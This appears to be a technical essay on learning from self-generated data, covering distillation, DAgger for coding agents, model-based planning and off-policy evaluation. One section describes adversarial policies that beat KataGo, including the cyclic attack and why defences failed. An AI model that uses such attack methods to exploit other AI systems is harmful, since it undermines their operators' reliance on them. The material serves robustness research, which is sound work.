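Retraining on self-generated data doesn't always converge. It is a case of *performative prediction*, in which a model changes the data it later receives. Suppose that publishing a forecast x changes the average outcome to 10 + kx, and that each new forecast equals the last average outcome. With k = 0.5, the forecasts go from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5 and approach 20, which remains accurate after publication. With k = −1, they alternate between 0 and 10 forever. Wang and colleagues note that the convergence results of Perdomo and colleagues require strong conditions, such as a smooth and strongly convex loss.

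Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network avoids this instability in their setting. When the label is the environment's best action, the same decision rule minimises the loss on every mix of histories, so a network that can represent this rule can fit new histories without losing accuracy on old ones. In the steering example, a network that receives the car's position as input can learn the correct response on both sides of the road at once. They saw no oscillation in their experiments.

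A stable loop can still fail to explore. Suppose a shop's expected sales at price p are either 56 − 7p or 36 − 3p, with equal probability. The best price is 4 in the first case and 6 in the second. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average, 5. At that price, expected sales are 21 in both cases, so if the random variation is also the same, the two cases can't be distinguished from sales and the price stays at 5 forever. The shop loses 7 coins of expected revenue per period in the first case and 3 in the second. Adding more of the network's own histories wouldn't help, because its predictions are already optimal for them.

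Wang and colleagues prove that such problems exist for pricing and linear bandits. They didn't see this failure in their experiments, and suggest that small errors in the trained network provided enough random variation to reveal the environment. An engineer who doesn't want to rely on these errors can add occasional random actions in deployment.

### Grading a language model's own text

Language models face the same circularity, because every word they write becomes part of the history for the next one. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model grades each token. The reward for a token is

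log₂ (teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token).

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −3.3 bits. Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is minus the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the student's own text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) credits DAgger as an inspiration. DAgger supplies the expert's action as the target, while here the teacher only scores the token the student chose.

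On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The lab cites results from the Qwen3 developers, whose student model initially scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. One reason is that distillation gives a reward for every token instead of one for the whole answer. The teacher also needs only a single pass to process the student's answer.

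In its own replication, the lab raised a student's score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that further training on the teacher's answers would have taken 9 times as much computation, or about 30 times as much if the teacher's answers didn't already exist. The lab calculated these ratios by extrapolating a trend to two million prompts, and it excluded the computation used to produce the starting model, which had already trained on 400,000 prompts with answers from a teacher.

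On-policy distillation can't teach a student something it never tries. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half, and the student always uses algebra. The student's answers never include a diagram, so the teacher never grades one. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the objective strongly penalises text that the teacher finds improbable but puts little direct penalty on leaving out things the teacher would do. Training on the teacher's own answers first can give the student some probability of drawing diagrams.

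In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested students on competition mathematics and trained them only on problems they currently failed. Accuracy on these problems declined in all eight configurations, even though the training divergence between student and teacher kept falling. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the training problems weren't concentrated on failures.

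An example from Thinking Machines Lab suggests a possible reason. The student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, which answers the question correctly on its own, penalises the tokens that begin this mistaken approach. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. If a student nearly always starts with a wrong approach, most of the teacher's grades may train it to continue that approach in the teacher's style.

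Long tasks make this worse. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), reports that the token-by-token signal is surprisingly brittle over long horizons. Starting the student from existing text can limit how far it drifts. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) has the student continue passages from a training corpus for at most 512 tokens before the teacher grades the result. This covers early drift but not what happens thousands of tokens later.

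If no stronger teacher is available, a copy of the student with extra information can sometimes grade the student's work. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which the copy sees a demonstration, or feedback on the attempt, and then rescores the student's text. The student trains without that information because it won't have it in deployment. Since the student wrote the text, the actions in the history don't reflect the copy's extra knowledge.

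### DAgger for language-model agents

A weak student often fails so early in a long task that the teacher has little worth grading. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* by letting the teacher do some of the work. Their agents fix bugs in real software projects over many turns. In each turn, the agent takes an action, such as a search or an edit, and the computer responds. The students have 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher is a coding model with 30 billion.

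At every turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts. The teacher always states what it would do, even when the student acts, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's answer. Training has five rounds of 512 tasks each, and the student trains three times on the data from each round. The teacher acts on every turn in the first round, on 80% in the second and on 60% in the last three. In a second version, the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher then finishes the task.

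The table shows the share of tasks solved on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
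| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher or student at random on each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 problems, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the best method's leads of 3.9 and 3.6 points over on-policy distillation could be partly luck, although it leads for both students. The reinforcement-learning result is weaker evidence because that training used only 293 tasks.

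Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the smaller student to the teacher on histories the student produced alone. For the cloned student, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. For both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. This divergence is more direct evidence of reduced covariate shift than the scores are, because it is measured on the histories that matter in deployment.

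The original guarantee for DAgger doesn't cover this schedule, because the teacher's share never falls below 60%. Even in the last round, the student has about a one in 10,000 chance of controlling all of the first ten turns of an episode. An alternative version, in which the student controls the opening turns for a length drawn uniformly from 0 to 40, gives it the first 20 turns in about half of all episodes, but did slightly worse. Covering long stretches of the student's own behaviour therefore can't be the whole explanation. Frequent handovers may help because they provide examples of recovery from many small deviations in episodes that still reach a useful end.

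On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't disclose. This method needs only the teacher's text, but the teacher has to write an answer on every turn, including those on which the student acts. The experiments covered only one kind of task, so they don't show whether the same schedule would work for an agent that browses the web or analyses data.

### What self-play left out of KataGo's training

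A system that generates its own histories still encounters only the environments in its training loop. KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. Its opponent is part of its environment, and in training that opponent was another copy of KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and it learned only from its own moves. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

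This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

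KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions that contained the attack. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a newer network that used only 32 search steps per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 search steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches.

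| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from attack positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, next attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

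The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won 4% when KataGo used 4,096. During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo also beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, given enough search. But a different attacker could find a new attack, usually another variant of the cyclic one.

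A coverage ratio explains part of this result. If 18% of games are against a particular attacker, then the ratio for that same attacker and KataGo policy is at most 5.6. The bound doesn't apply to a new attacker, which can seek out positions that the old one never created. The networks also failed to learn a rule that worked for all the variants, even though they were trained on many examples. To a human player, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

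The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that makes the same mistake may never expose it, but they can't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents. The computation required is an obstacle, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

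### Mixing shares, regeneration and stopping

Training should begin with histories from a fixed policy or an expert, then add the learner's own once it can complete at least some tasks. A reasonable starting mix is one third fixed and two thirds self-generated, with one policy chosen to act for each whole episode. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the exact share isn't critical as long as at least a third of the histories are the learner's own. In long tasks where the learner still fails early, the teacher can act on some turns. Training should then also include some episodes that the learner controls throughout, because turn-by-turn mixing almost never produces them.

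Rare but dangerous situations and known attackers need a reserved share of the training histories, because the learner may avoid them in its own episodes or, like KataGo, face an opponent that never creates them.

To decide when to regenerate histories, an engineer can run the current network on a few hundred new tasks and measure its divergence from the teacher, or its disagreement with the correct actions, on both the new and the stored histories. If the error is clearly higher on the new histories, the stored ones are out of date. Generating a new batch at every iteration is simpler when episodes take little compute, as in the bandit simulator, but a few large rounds are more practical when they take a lot, as in the software experiments. Keeping old data prevents the network from forgetting how to handle earlier mistakes, but a small network may do better if the engineer gives less weight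 to mistakes it no longer makes.

Training can stop when the error on newly generated histories and the return on held-out tasks have both stayed level for several rounds. A falling training loss isn't enough, since Yang and colleagues' student models became less accurate while their training loss fell. The engineer should then choose among the saved policies by running them, and test the winner again on new episodes. If 20 policies each succeed half the time and the engineer tries each on 100 episodes, the best will appear to succeed about 59% of the time by luck alone.

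If someone may attack the deployed system, the engineer should also freeze the final version and train new attackers against it, with resources based on what a real attacker could have. A high win rate against the attackers used in training is poor evidence of safety against others. If the new attackers succeed, the engineer can add their games to the training data and retrain, but the result is a different system that needs another test with attackers trained against it.

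## Planning with a model trained on simulated histories

The attackers in the KataGo experiments searched for positions that the program misjudged. A *planner* can similarly exploit errors in its own learned model. It tries out policies in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted return, which favours policies whose returns the model overestimates.

The ten-digit lock is an extreme case. A planner that compares all 1,024 strings picks ten zeros, because the model predicts that they pay 0.75 coins on average and that every other string pays 0.5. The prediction is correct for the other strings, but ten zeros actually pay 0.25, so the planner loses 0.25 coins. Picking a string at random would lose only 0.0002 coins on average. If the model had underestimated the payout for ten zeros, the planner would have chosen another string and lost nothing.

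Small random errors are enough to make a planner overestimate its return. Suppose every string yields a reward half the time and the model's forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 1,024 forecasts will then be about 56%. Choosing the string with that forecast doesn't lower the planner's return, because all strings are equally good, but the forecast is about 6 percentage points too high.

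### Longer searches and worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect on published world models. In their Wall task, an agent must get through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws new sequences around those, and repeats. On 148 problems, the researchers carried out the current plan after every round.

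The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round solved. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this failure rate was 14% to 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

Keeping the planned actions within the range of the training data helped on the Wall task but lowered success on two others. In one of these, where the agent moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions had been out of range before this restriction. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

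The model's output was almost no help in identifying plans that would fail. Given one failed and one successful plan, the predicted distance to the goal would identify the failed one 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on the cube task, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted final state's distance from the training data did no better, at 47% and 46%. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like the goal, so those endings looked normal whether or not the plan worked.

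### The planning bound

Write V(π) for the true value of a policy π, averaged over the prior, and V̂(π) for the value that the learned model implies. Let π̂ be the planner's choice and π* the policy with the highest true value. The planner's loss is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The right-hand side adds and subtracts the two model values, so the equation always holds. The middle bracket can't be positive if π̂ is the best policy in the model. If the planner's search falls short of the model's best by up to ζ, the bracket is at most ζ. The outer brackets are the value errors of two particular policies, and the earlier bound for a fixed policy applies to each. With κ* and κ̂ for their coverage ratios and η for the training error budget, Suwandi obtains

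loss ≤ ζ + √((ln 2 / 2) × η) × (√κ* + √κ̂).

In the lock example, suppose π* picks at random among the 1,023 good strings. The model predicts these correctly, so the first bracket is zero. The second is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the third is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The three sum to 0.25, which is the loss. When the training presses are random, κ* is about 1 and κ̂ is 1,024, which gives a bound of 0.54.

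The training data have to cover both the policy the planner chooses and the best policy, because an error in either one's value can mislead the planner. In the lock, the model overestimates the chosen policy. In the earlier one-step example, it underestimates the best policy. It predicts that an untried action will be rewarded 10% of the time, when the true rate is 90%, so the planner stays with a safe action that is rewarded half the time. The brackets are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, so the planner loses 0.4 even though the model is perfect on every history the planner produces. The ratio is 1 for the chosen policy and infinite for the best policy.

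The planning bound can still be useful when the ratio is infinite. If a policy rarely enters poorly covered branches, an engineer can replace the square-root term for that policy with the earlier two-part bound, which adds the probability of entering such a branch. This doesn't help with the untried action, because the best policy takes that action in every episode.

After the planner chooses a policy, the engineer can calculate κ̂ from the two policies' action probabilities, but the best policy remains unknown. A guarantee that holds before planning requires a bound on the ratio for every policy the planner might choose.

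### Near ties and value gaps

Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 1 with probability 50%, as the model predicts. A risky action yields the same reward with probability 45%, but the model predicts 55%, and the simulation policy takes this action in 10% of episodes. The model's training error is then 0.0029 bits, and the planner picks the risky action and loses 0.05 in expected reward. If the true probability is instead 49.5% and the model predicts 50.5%, the training error falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, 0.000029 bits. The planner still picks the risky action, and its loss falls only to a tenth, 0.005.

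This happens because, for a small error, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error, while the loss grows in proportion to the error. When two actions are nearly tied, even a small error can reverse their order. So no bound proportional to κη can hold in every case, even if the data cover both actions.

A clear winner makes the planner's task easier. Suppose the planner chooses from a finite list of policies, no ratio on the list exceeds κ, and the best policy beats the next-best value by a gap Δ. If the planner finds the model's best policy exactly, the planning bound is at most √(2 ln 2 × κη). The loss is either zero or at least Δ, because no policy on the list has a value in between. So if the bound is below Δ, the loss must be zero. That requires

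η < Δ² / (2 ln 2 × κ).

With a ratio of 10 and a gap of 0.1, a budget below 0.00072 bits guarantees an optimal choice. Suwandi also states the result as a loss of at most 2 ln 2 × κη / Δ, which shrinks in proportion to the budget rather than to its square root. For the strings of the lock, the gap is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.000044 bits, so the actual budget of 0.00077 bits is about 18 times too large for the guarantee.

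The list has to be finite. Otherwise it could include policies that follow the best one in 99.9% of episodes, or 99.99%, and so on, which would leave no gap.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model can avoid misordering policies. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true values. If the candidates include every policy whose rule may change over time, a model either ranks them all correctly or reverses at least one pair, except when all policies have the same value. The paper proves similar results for other large sets of policies, but leaves open what would guarantee a useful model without reversals on a finite set.

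A reversed pair doesn't necessarily harm the planner's performance, since both policies may be poor or nearly equal. The paper therefore also defines a weaker form of exploitation that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which this form can't occur.

### A reversal that the average conceals

The planning bound covers the loss averaged over environments. Suwandi gives an example showing how much the loss in a single environment can differ from that average. A player gets one pull on a slot machine with two levers, and the machine is equally likely to be either of two kinds. On the first kind, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever always pays 0. The second kind is the reverse, so each lever is worth 0.5 on average. A planner with the exact mixture breaks the tie by pulling left. The learned model gives the right lever a 51% chance of paying, so its planner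 pulls right.

On the first kind of machine, the player's return falls from 1 to 0. On the second it rises from 0 to 1, so the average loss is zero. If the simulation policy pulls both levers equally often, the budget is only 0.00014 bits and the coverage ratio is 2. The reversal remains however small the model's error becomes. If the two kinds of machine were two groups of patients who need different drugs, the first group would do worse even though the average loss was zero. An engineer who can identify the environments in a simulator should compare returns separately in each.

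### Retraining on the planner's own histories

If the engineer can run the planner's policy, the resulting histories will include the branches that the model overrates. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an algorithm by applying the idea of DAgger to models instead of policies:

1. Start with an initial model and find the best policy for it.
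2. Collect new data from the real system, half by running the current policy and half from a fixed exploratory source, such as an expert's runs.
3. Fit a new model to all the data so far.
4. Find the best policy for the new model, and repeat from step 2.

At the end, the engineer uses the policy with the lowest real cost, or draws one of the policies at random for each episode.

To see why the data should be half and half, compare the planner's policy with any other policy that one would like to match. Let C be this comparator's coverage ratio relative to the exploratory data, and let B be a constant that converts prediction error into lost return. With exact planning,

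lost return ≤ (B/2) × (error on the planner's data + error on the comparator's data)
≤ (B/2) × (error on the planner's data + C × error on the exploratory data)
≤ B × C × (average error on the half-and-half data).

The last step uses C ≥ 1. The planner's own ratio has disappeared because the planner's data now make up half of the total. When Ross and Bagnell analysed a model trained only once, on exploratory data, that ratio stayed in the bound, and they constructed examples in which the bound holds with equality.

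The engineer fits each model before collecting data from the planner that uses it, so the guarantee, like DAgger's, applies to the average over all rounds and requires a no-regret training method. It covers the last policy only if the planners' behaviour stabilises.

"Agnostic" means that none of the available models has to be exactly right. But one must predict all the collected data well, and the planner must find nearly optimal policies for its models. The exploratory data should also resemble the behaviour of a good policy. If no model fits, the method may fail, but the training error will be high. By contrast, a model trained once can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy.

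In the lock example, half of the new episodes from one round of retraining contain ten zeros. A model that can represent the lock soon learns that this string yields a reward 25% of the time, and the planner switches to another string. If the model overestimated hundreds of strings, the planner might have to try them one after another. In the one-step example, only the exploratory half of the new episodes helps, because the planner's own data would contain only the safe action.

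Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover, or circle with its nose pointing inwards. They tried three exploratory sources: states near the desired path, an expert's flights, and an expert's flights with noise. Retraining led to good controllers with all three sources, while in each hovering test a model trained only once did so with just one. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of exploration in later rounds.

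This remedy requires running policies that may be bad. *SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, notes that exploration in driving means failing. In its method, engineers stage failures offline for an expert to annotate, then refit the model online on the states the planner reaches.

### Pessimism

Sometimes nobody can run the planner's policy before deployment. Jiang and Xie mention adaptive clinical trials and online education, where accurate simulators are hard to build and a bad experiment can harm people. A planner for such a case can protect itself by assuming the worst about whatever the logged data leave uncertain. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, give a general algorithm:

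1. From a set of candidate models, find the one that makes the logged data most likely.
2. Keep every candidate whose predictions on the logged data are close to that model's, with a tolerance that shrinks as the data grow.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of the remaining models.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The remaining models agree where data are plentiful but can differ widely where data are scarce, so a policy that relies on branches with little data gets a low score.

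Let L(π) be the lowest value from step 3. If the true model is among those kept, L(π) can't exceed V(π). Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − L(π*).

The first step replaces V(π̂) with something no larger, and the second holds because the planner chose the policy with the highest L. What is left is the evaluation error for π* alone. The data therefore need to cover only the policy that one hopes to match, and π* can stand for any such policy. With N candidate models, n data points and a discount factor γ, Uehara and Sun prove that the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

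√(C log(N/δ) / n) / (1 − γ)²,

where C is at most the comparator's coverage ratio on states and actions.

This approach requires a stronger assumption than Ross and Bagnell's, that the true model is one of the candidates. Otherwise, the worst remaining model may still be too optimistic. Searching over all policies and all remaining models can also take too much computation. Practical methods usually subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever several trained models disagree, as the imitation method MILO does.

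With random data from the lock, a pessimistic planner would press more or less at random. Each string is rare in the data, so its lowest possible value is low. A policy that presses at random has a coverage ratio of 1, and its lowest possible value approaches 0.5 with far less data than any single string's does. By pressing this way, the planner would lose about 0.0002 instead of 0.25.

Pessimism doesn't help in the one-step example. The data are consistent with a model in which the untried action never yields a reward, so the planner stays with the safe action and still loses 0.4. The guarantee allows this because the data don't cover the better policy.

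### Evidence for and against penalties

Tian and colleagues improved their planners by penalising inconsistency between a plan's actions and its predicted states, rather than unfamiliarity. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and infers the sum of the five actions between them, not each action, because many different sequences of five actions connect the same two states. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to the inferred sum. On Wall, this raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. With another planner and model, success rose from 56% to 94%. The penalty added at most 3.1% to planning time.

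These results support some penalties, but not one based on the distance from predicted states to the training data, which had failed to separate good plans from bad ones. Correcting the data also worked. The bad plans on Wall exploited position labels that did not match the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

The case against pessimism is that it rules out good actions along with bad ones. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start with a two-armed bandit whose data contain only the first arm, which gives a reward half the time. They trained an ensemble of models on these data, and the models' predictions for the second arm differed. With a large enough penalty for such differences, the planner never pulls the second arm. They also trained a policy without the penalty to do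 well on average across the ensemble, and it learned to try the second arm and then settle on whichever arm was better.

An episode has 100 pulls. If the second arm pays 90% of the time, the pessimistic planner earns about 50 coins, and a policy that switches early earns nearly 90. If the second arm pays 10% of the time, ten trial pulls cost only about four coins. Trying the second arm requires an ensemble in which some models predict that it pays well, and a deployment that can tolerate early mistakes, unlike a one-pull episode, which leaves no time to learn.

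Uehara and Sun had already proved that a method of this kind can work without explicit pessimism. Their second algorithm repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and slightly improves the policy within it. Its guarantee requires only partial coverage but holds on average over the prior, so it has the same weakness as the guarantee in the example of the casino with two kinds of machine.

Ni and colleagues scaled the idea up to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models and simulates runs, each in a single model, with a policy that reads the whole history. These runs often last hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier methods simulate only a few steps and then add a learned estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. The longer the run, the less weight that estimate has. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps and 0.7% after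 500.

NEUBAY beat the previous best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It averaged 80.1 on the main group of walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On tasks where a four-legged robot crosses a maze, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing method that also learned a model of the environment. Its results depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

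Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY itself. The table gives average scores, excluding manipulation and maze tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
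| Manipulation with a robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered scores on average. This comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for that version. The averages also obscure large gains on individual datasets, such as one for a hopping robot where a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

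NEUBAY also guards against model error by stopping a simulated run as soon as the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. This keeps the policy from collecting imaginary rewards far from that data. The experiments therefore show that a planner can do without reward penalties, but they don't show that it can rely on its model everywhere.

The best penalty strength differed between datasets. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. An engineer who has only logs would have to choose both those settings and the penalty strength without seeing how the resulting policies perform.

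## What logged histories cannot show about another policy

With a faithful simulator, an engineer can run a candidate policy and average its returns. A hospital or an online school often has only the records of the policy it already uses, and must infer from them how another policy would perform, a task called *off-policy evaluation*. Importance weighting can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon because, as Jiang and Xie explain, it ignores states and treats episodes as a tree that branches at every step. Methods that use states can do much better if the engineer can observe those states.

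### Hidden states

Suppose a candidate route for a warehouse robot runs from room A through room B to room C. No logged episode follows the whole route, but some go from A to B and others from B to C. If the log records the room at every step, the engineer can estimate each move separately and combine the results, because what happens after B doesn't depend on how the robot got there. The data only have to cover each combination of room and action.

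If the rooms look alike and the log contains only camera images, the engineer can't pick out the robot's visits to B, even if there were thousands. Treating the whole history as the state is always safe, but *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024) notes that the coverage ratio then grows exponentially with the horizon.

Researchers have looked for conditions on the hidden states that would avoid this. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, use two. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with hidden states.)

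*Belief coverage* is a condition on the past. A belief is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the history so far. The logged histories must produce beliefs that differ enough for the engineer to separate the effects of the states. If the robot is in each of two rooms half the time but every history leaves the odds at 50:50, belief coverage fails, because every history gives the same blend of the two rooms. If b is the belief written as a column of numbers, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of bbᵀ over logged histories must be at least 1/C_H. When every history determines the room, the smallest possible C_H is one divided by the frequency of the rarest room.

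*Outcome coverage* requires that what the log records from a given step onwards help identify the hidden state at that step. Its constant, C_F, is 1 if the rest of the record always identifies the state, and infinite if two states lead to identical records. The stricter, single-step version requires the current observation to be informative by itself, while the multi-step version lets the engineer use the whole remaining record, including the logger's later actions.

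A third constant, C_A, says that the logger takes every action with probability at least 1/C_A after every history.

### Which combinations allow evaluation

Zhang and Jiang ask when the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with the horizon, the three constants, the required accuracy and the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The answer depends partly on whether each policy is memoryless, meaning that it chooses actions from the current observation alone, and partly on the method. A *model-free* method applies the target policy only to histories in the log. A *model-based* method fits a model of the environment and can run the target policy inside it.

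| Logging policy | Target policy | Version of outcome coverage | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | History-dependent | Either | No | Yes |
| History-dependent | History-dependent | Single-step | No | Yes |
| History-dependent | History-dependent | Multi-step | No | Open in 2025, now no |

The model-free failures occur even when the engineer knows the environment completely. In Zhang and Jiang's example, the robot can go left or right at every step, but its reward depends only on its last move before the final step, which earns 1 for left and 0 for right. Two target policies always go left before that move, then one goes left and the other goes right. Their values are 1 and 0, but they behave identically after any history that contains a move to the right. If the deciding move comes after 20 others, a logger that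 moves at random produces the only history after which they act differently about once in a million episodes. Until then, a model-free method has to give both policies the same value. A model-based method can run both in the known environment and get the right values without any logs.

The model-based method is simple. It discards candidate models that lack outcome coverage, picks the remaining one that makes the logs most likely, and runs the target policy in it. With N candidate models and n episodes, its value error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

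H² C_F² C_A C_H √(log(N/δ) / n).

If the constants stay the same, doubling the horizon H requires 16 times as many episodes.

The step that discards models is necessary. Suppose the candidate models have a separate hidden state for every sequence of actions, and two of them differ only in what happens after the agent moves right at every step. Logs of random actions almost never contain that sequence, so we can't tell from them which candidate is correct or what a policy that always moves right is worth. Outcome coverage rules out such models. A neural network that can respond differently to every history resembles them, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

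The table also shows that a memoryless logger can be good enough to evaluate a target policy that uses its whole history, which Zhang and Jiang call somewhat counter-intuitive. This works because, under a memoryless logger, the past affects the rest of the record only through the hidden state, so the engineer can combine evidence from different histories that lead to the same belief. If the logger has a memory, the record can continue differently after two histories that lead to the same belief.

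### The two-lane corridor

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the last model-based entry was also a "no". Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proved it using a two-lane corridor. An agent moves forward one column per step and has three actions. "Continue" keeps it in its lane, an upper gate puts it in the upper lane, and a lower gate puts it in the lower lane. The lanes look the same. At the end, the agent earns one coin with probability 25% in the upper lane and 75% in the lower lane.

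Two candidate environments are identical except that continuing on the first step leads to the upper lane in environment A and to the lower lane in environment B. The target policy always continues, so its value is 0.25 in A and 0.75 in B.

The logger picks its first action uniformly. After that, its probabilities depend on which gates it has used:

| Gates used so far | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
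|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Most recent was the upper gate | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Most recent was the lower gate | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The logger never sees the lane or learns which environment it is in, so it satisfies the common-policy condition.

Once the agent has passed through a gate, its lane depends only on the most recent gate. The rest of the record then has the same distribution in A and B, and the effect of the first move is gone. Only an episode without any gates carries information about the target's value. The probability of such an episode is

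(1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2).

All three constants nevertheless stay small at every horizon. The logger takes each action with probability at least 1/6, so C_A is 6. In either environment, the past actions determine the lane, and from the second step on, the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time, so C_H is 3.

Outcome coverage holds because the logger's choice of gate depends on its earlier choices. In environment A, an agent in the lower lane must have got there through the lower gate, so the logger chooses that gate again with probability 2/3. If the agent is in the upper lane, the probability of choosing the lower gate is only 1/6. The next action is therefore good evidence of the current lane, and Jajoo shows that C_F is at most 35/9. But this inference concerns only the current lane and assumes environment A. The target's value depends on where the first move led, and the logger's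 later actions contain no information about that.

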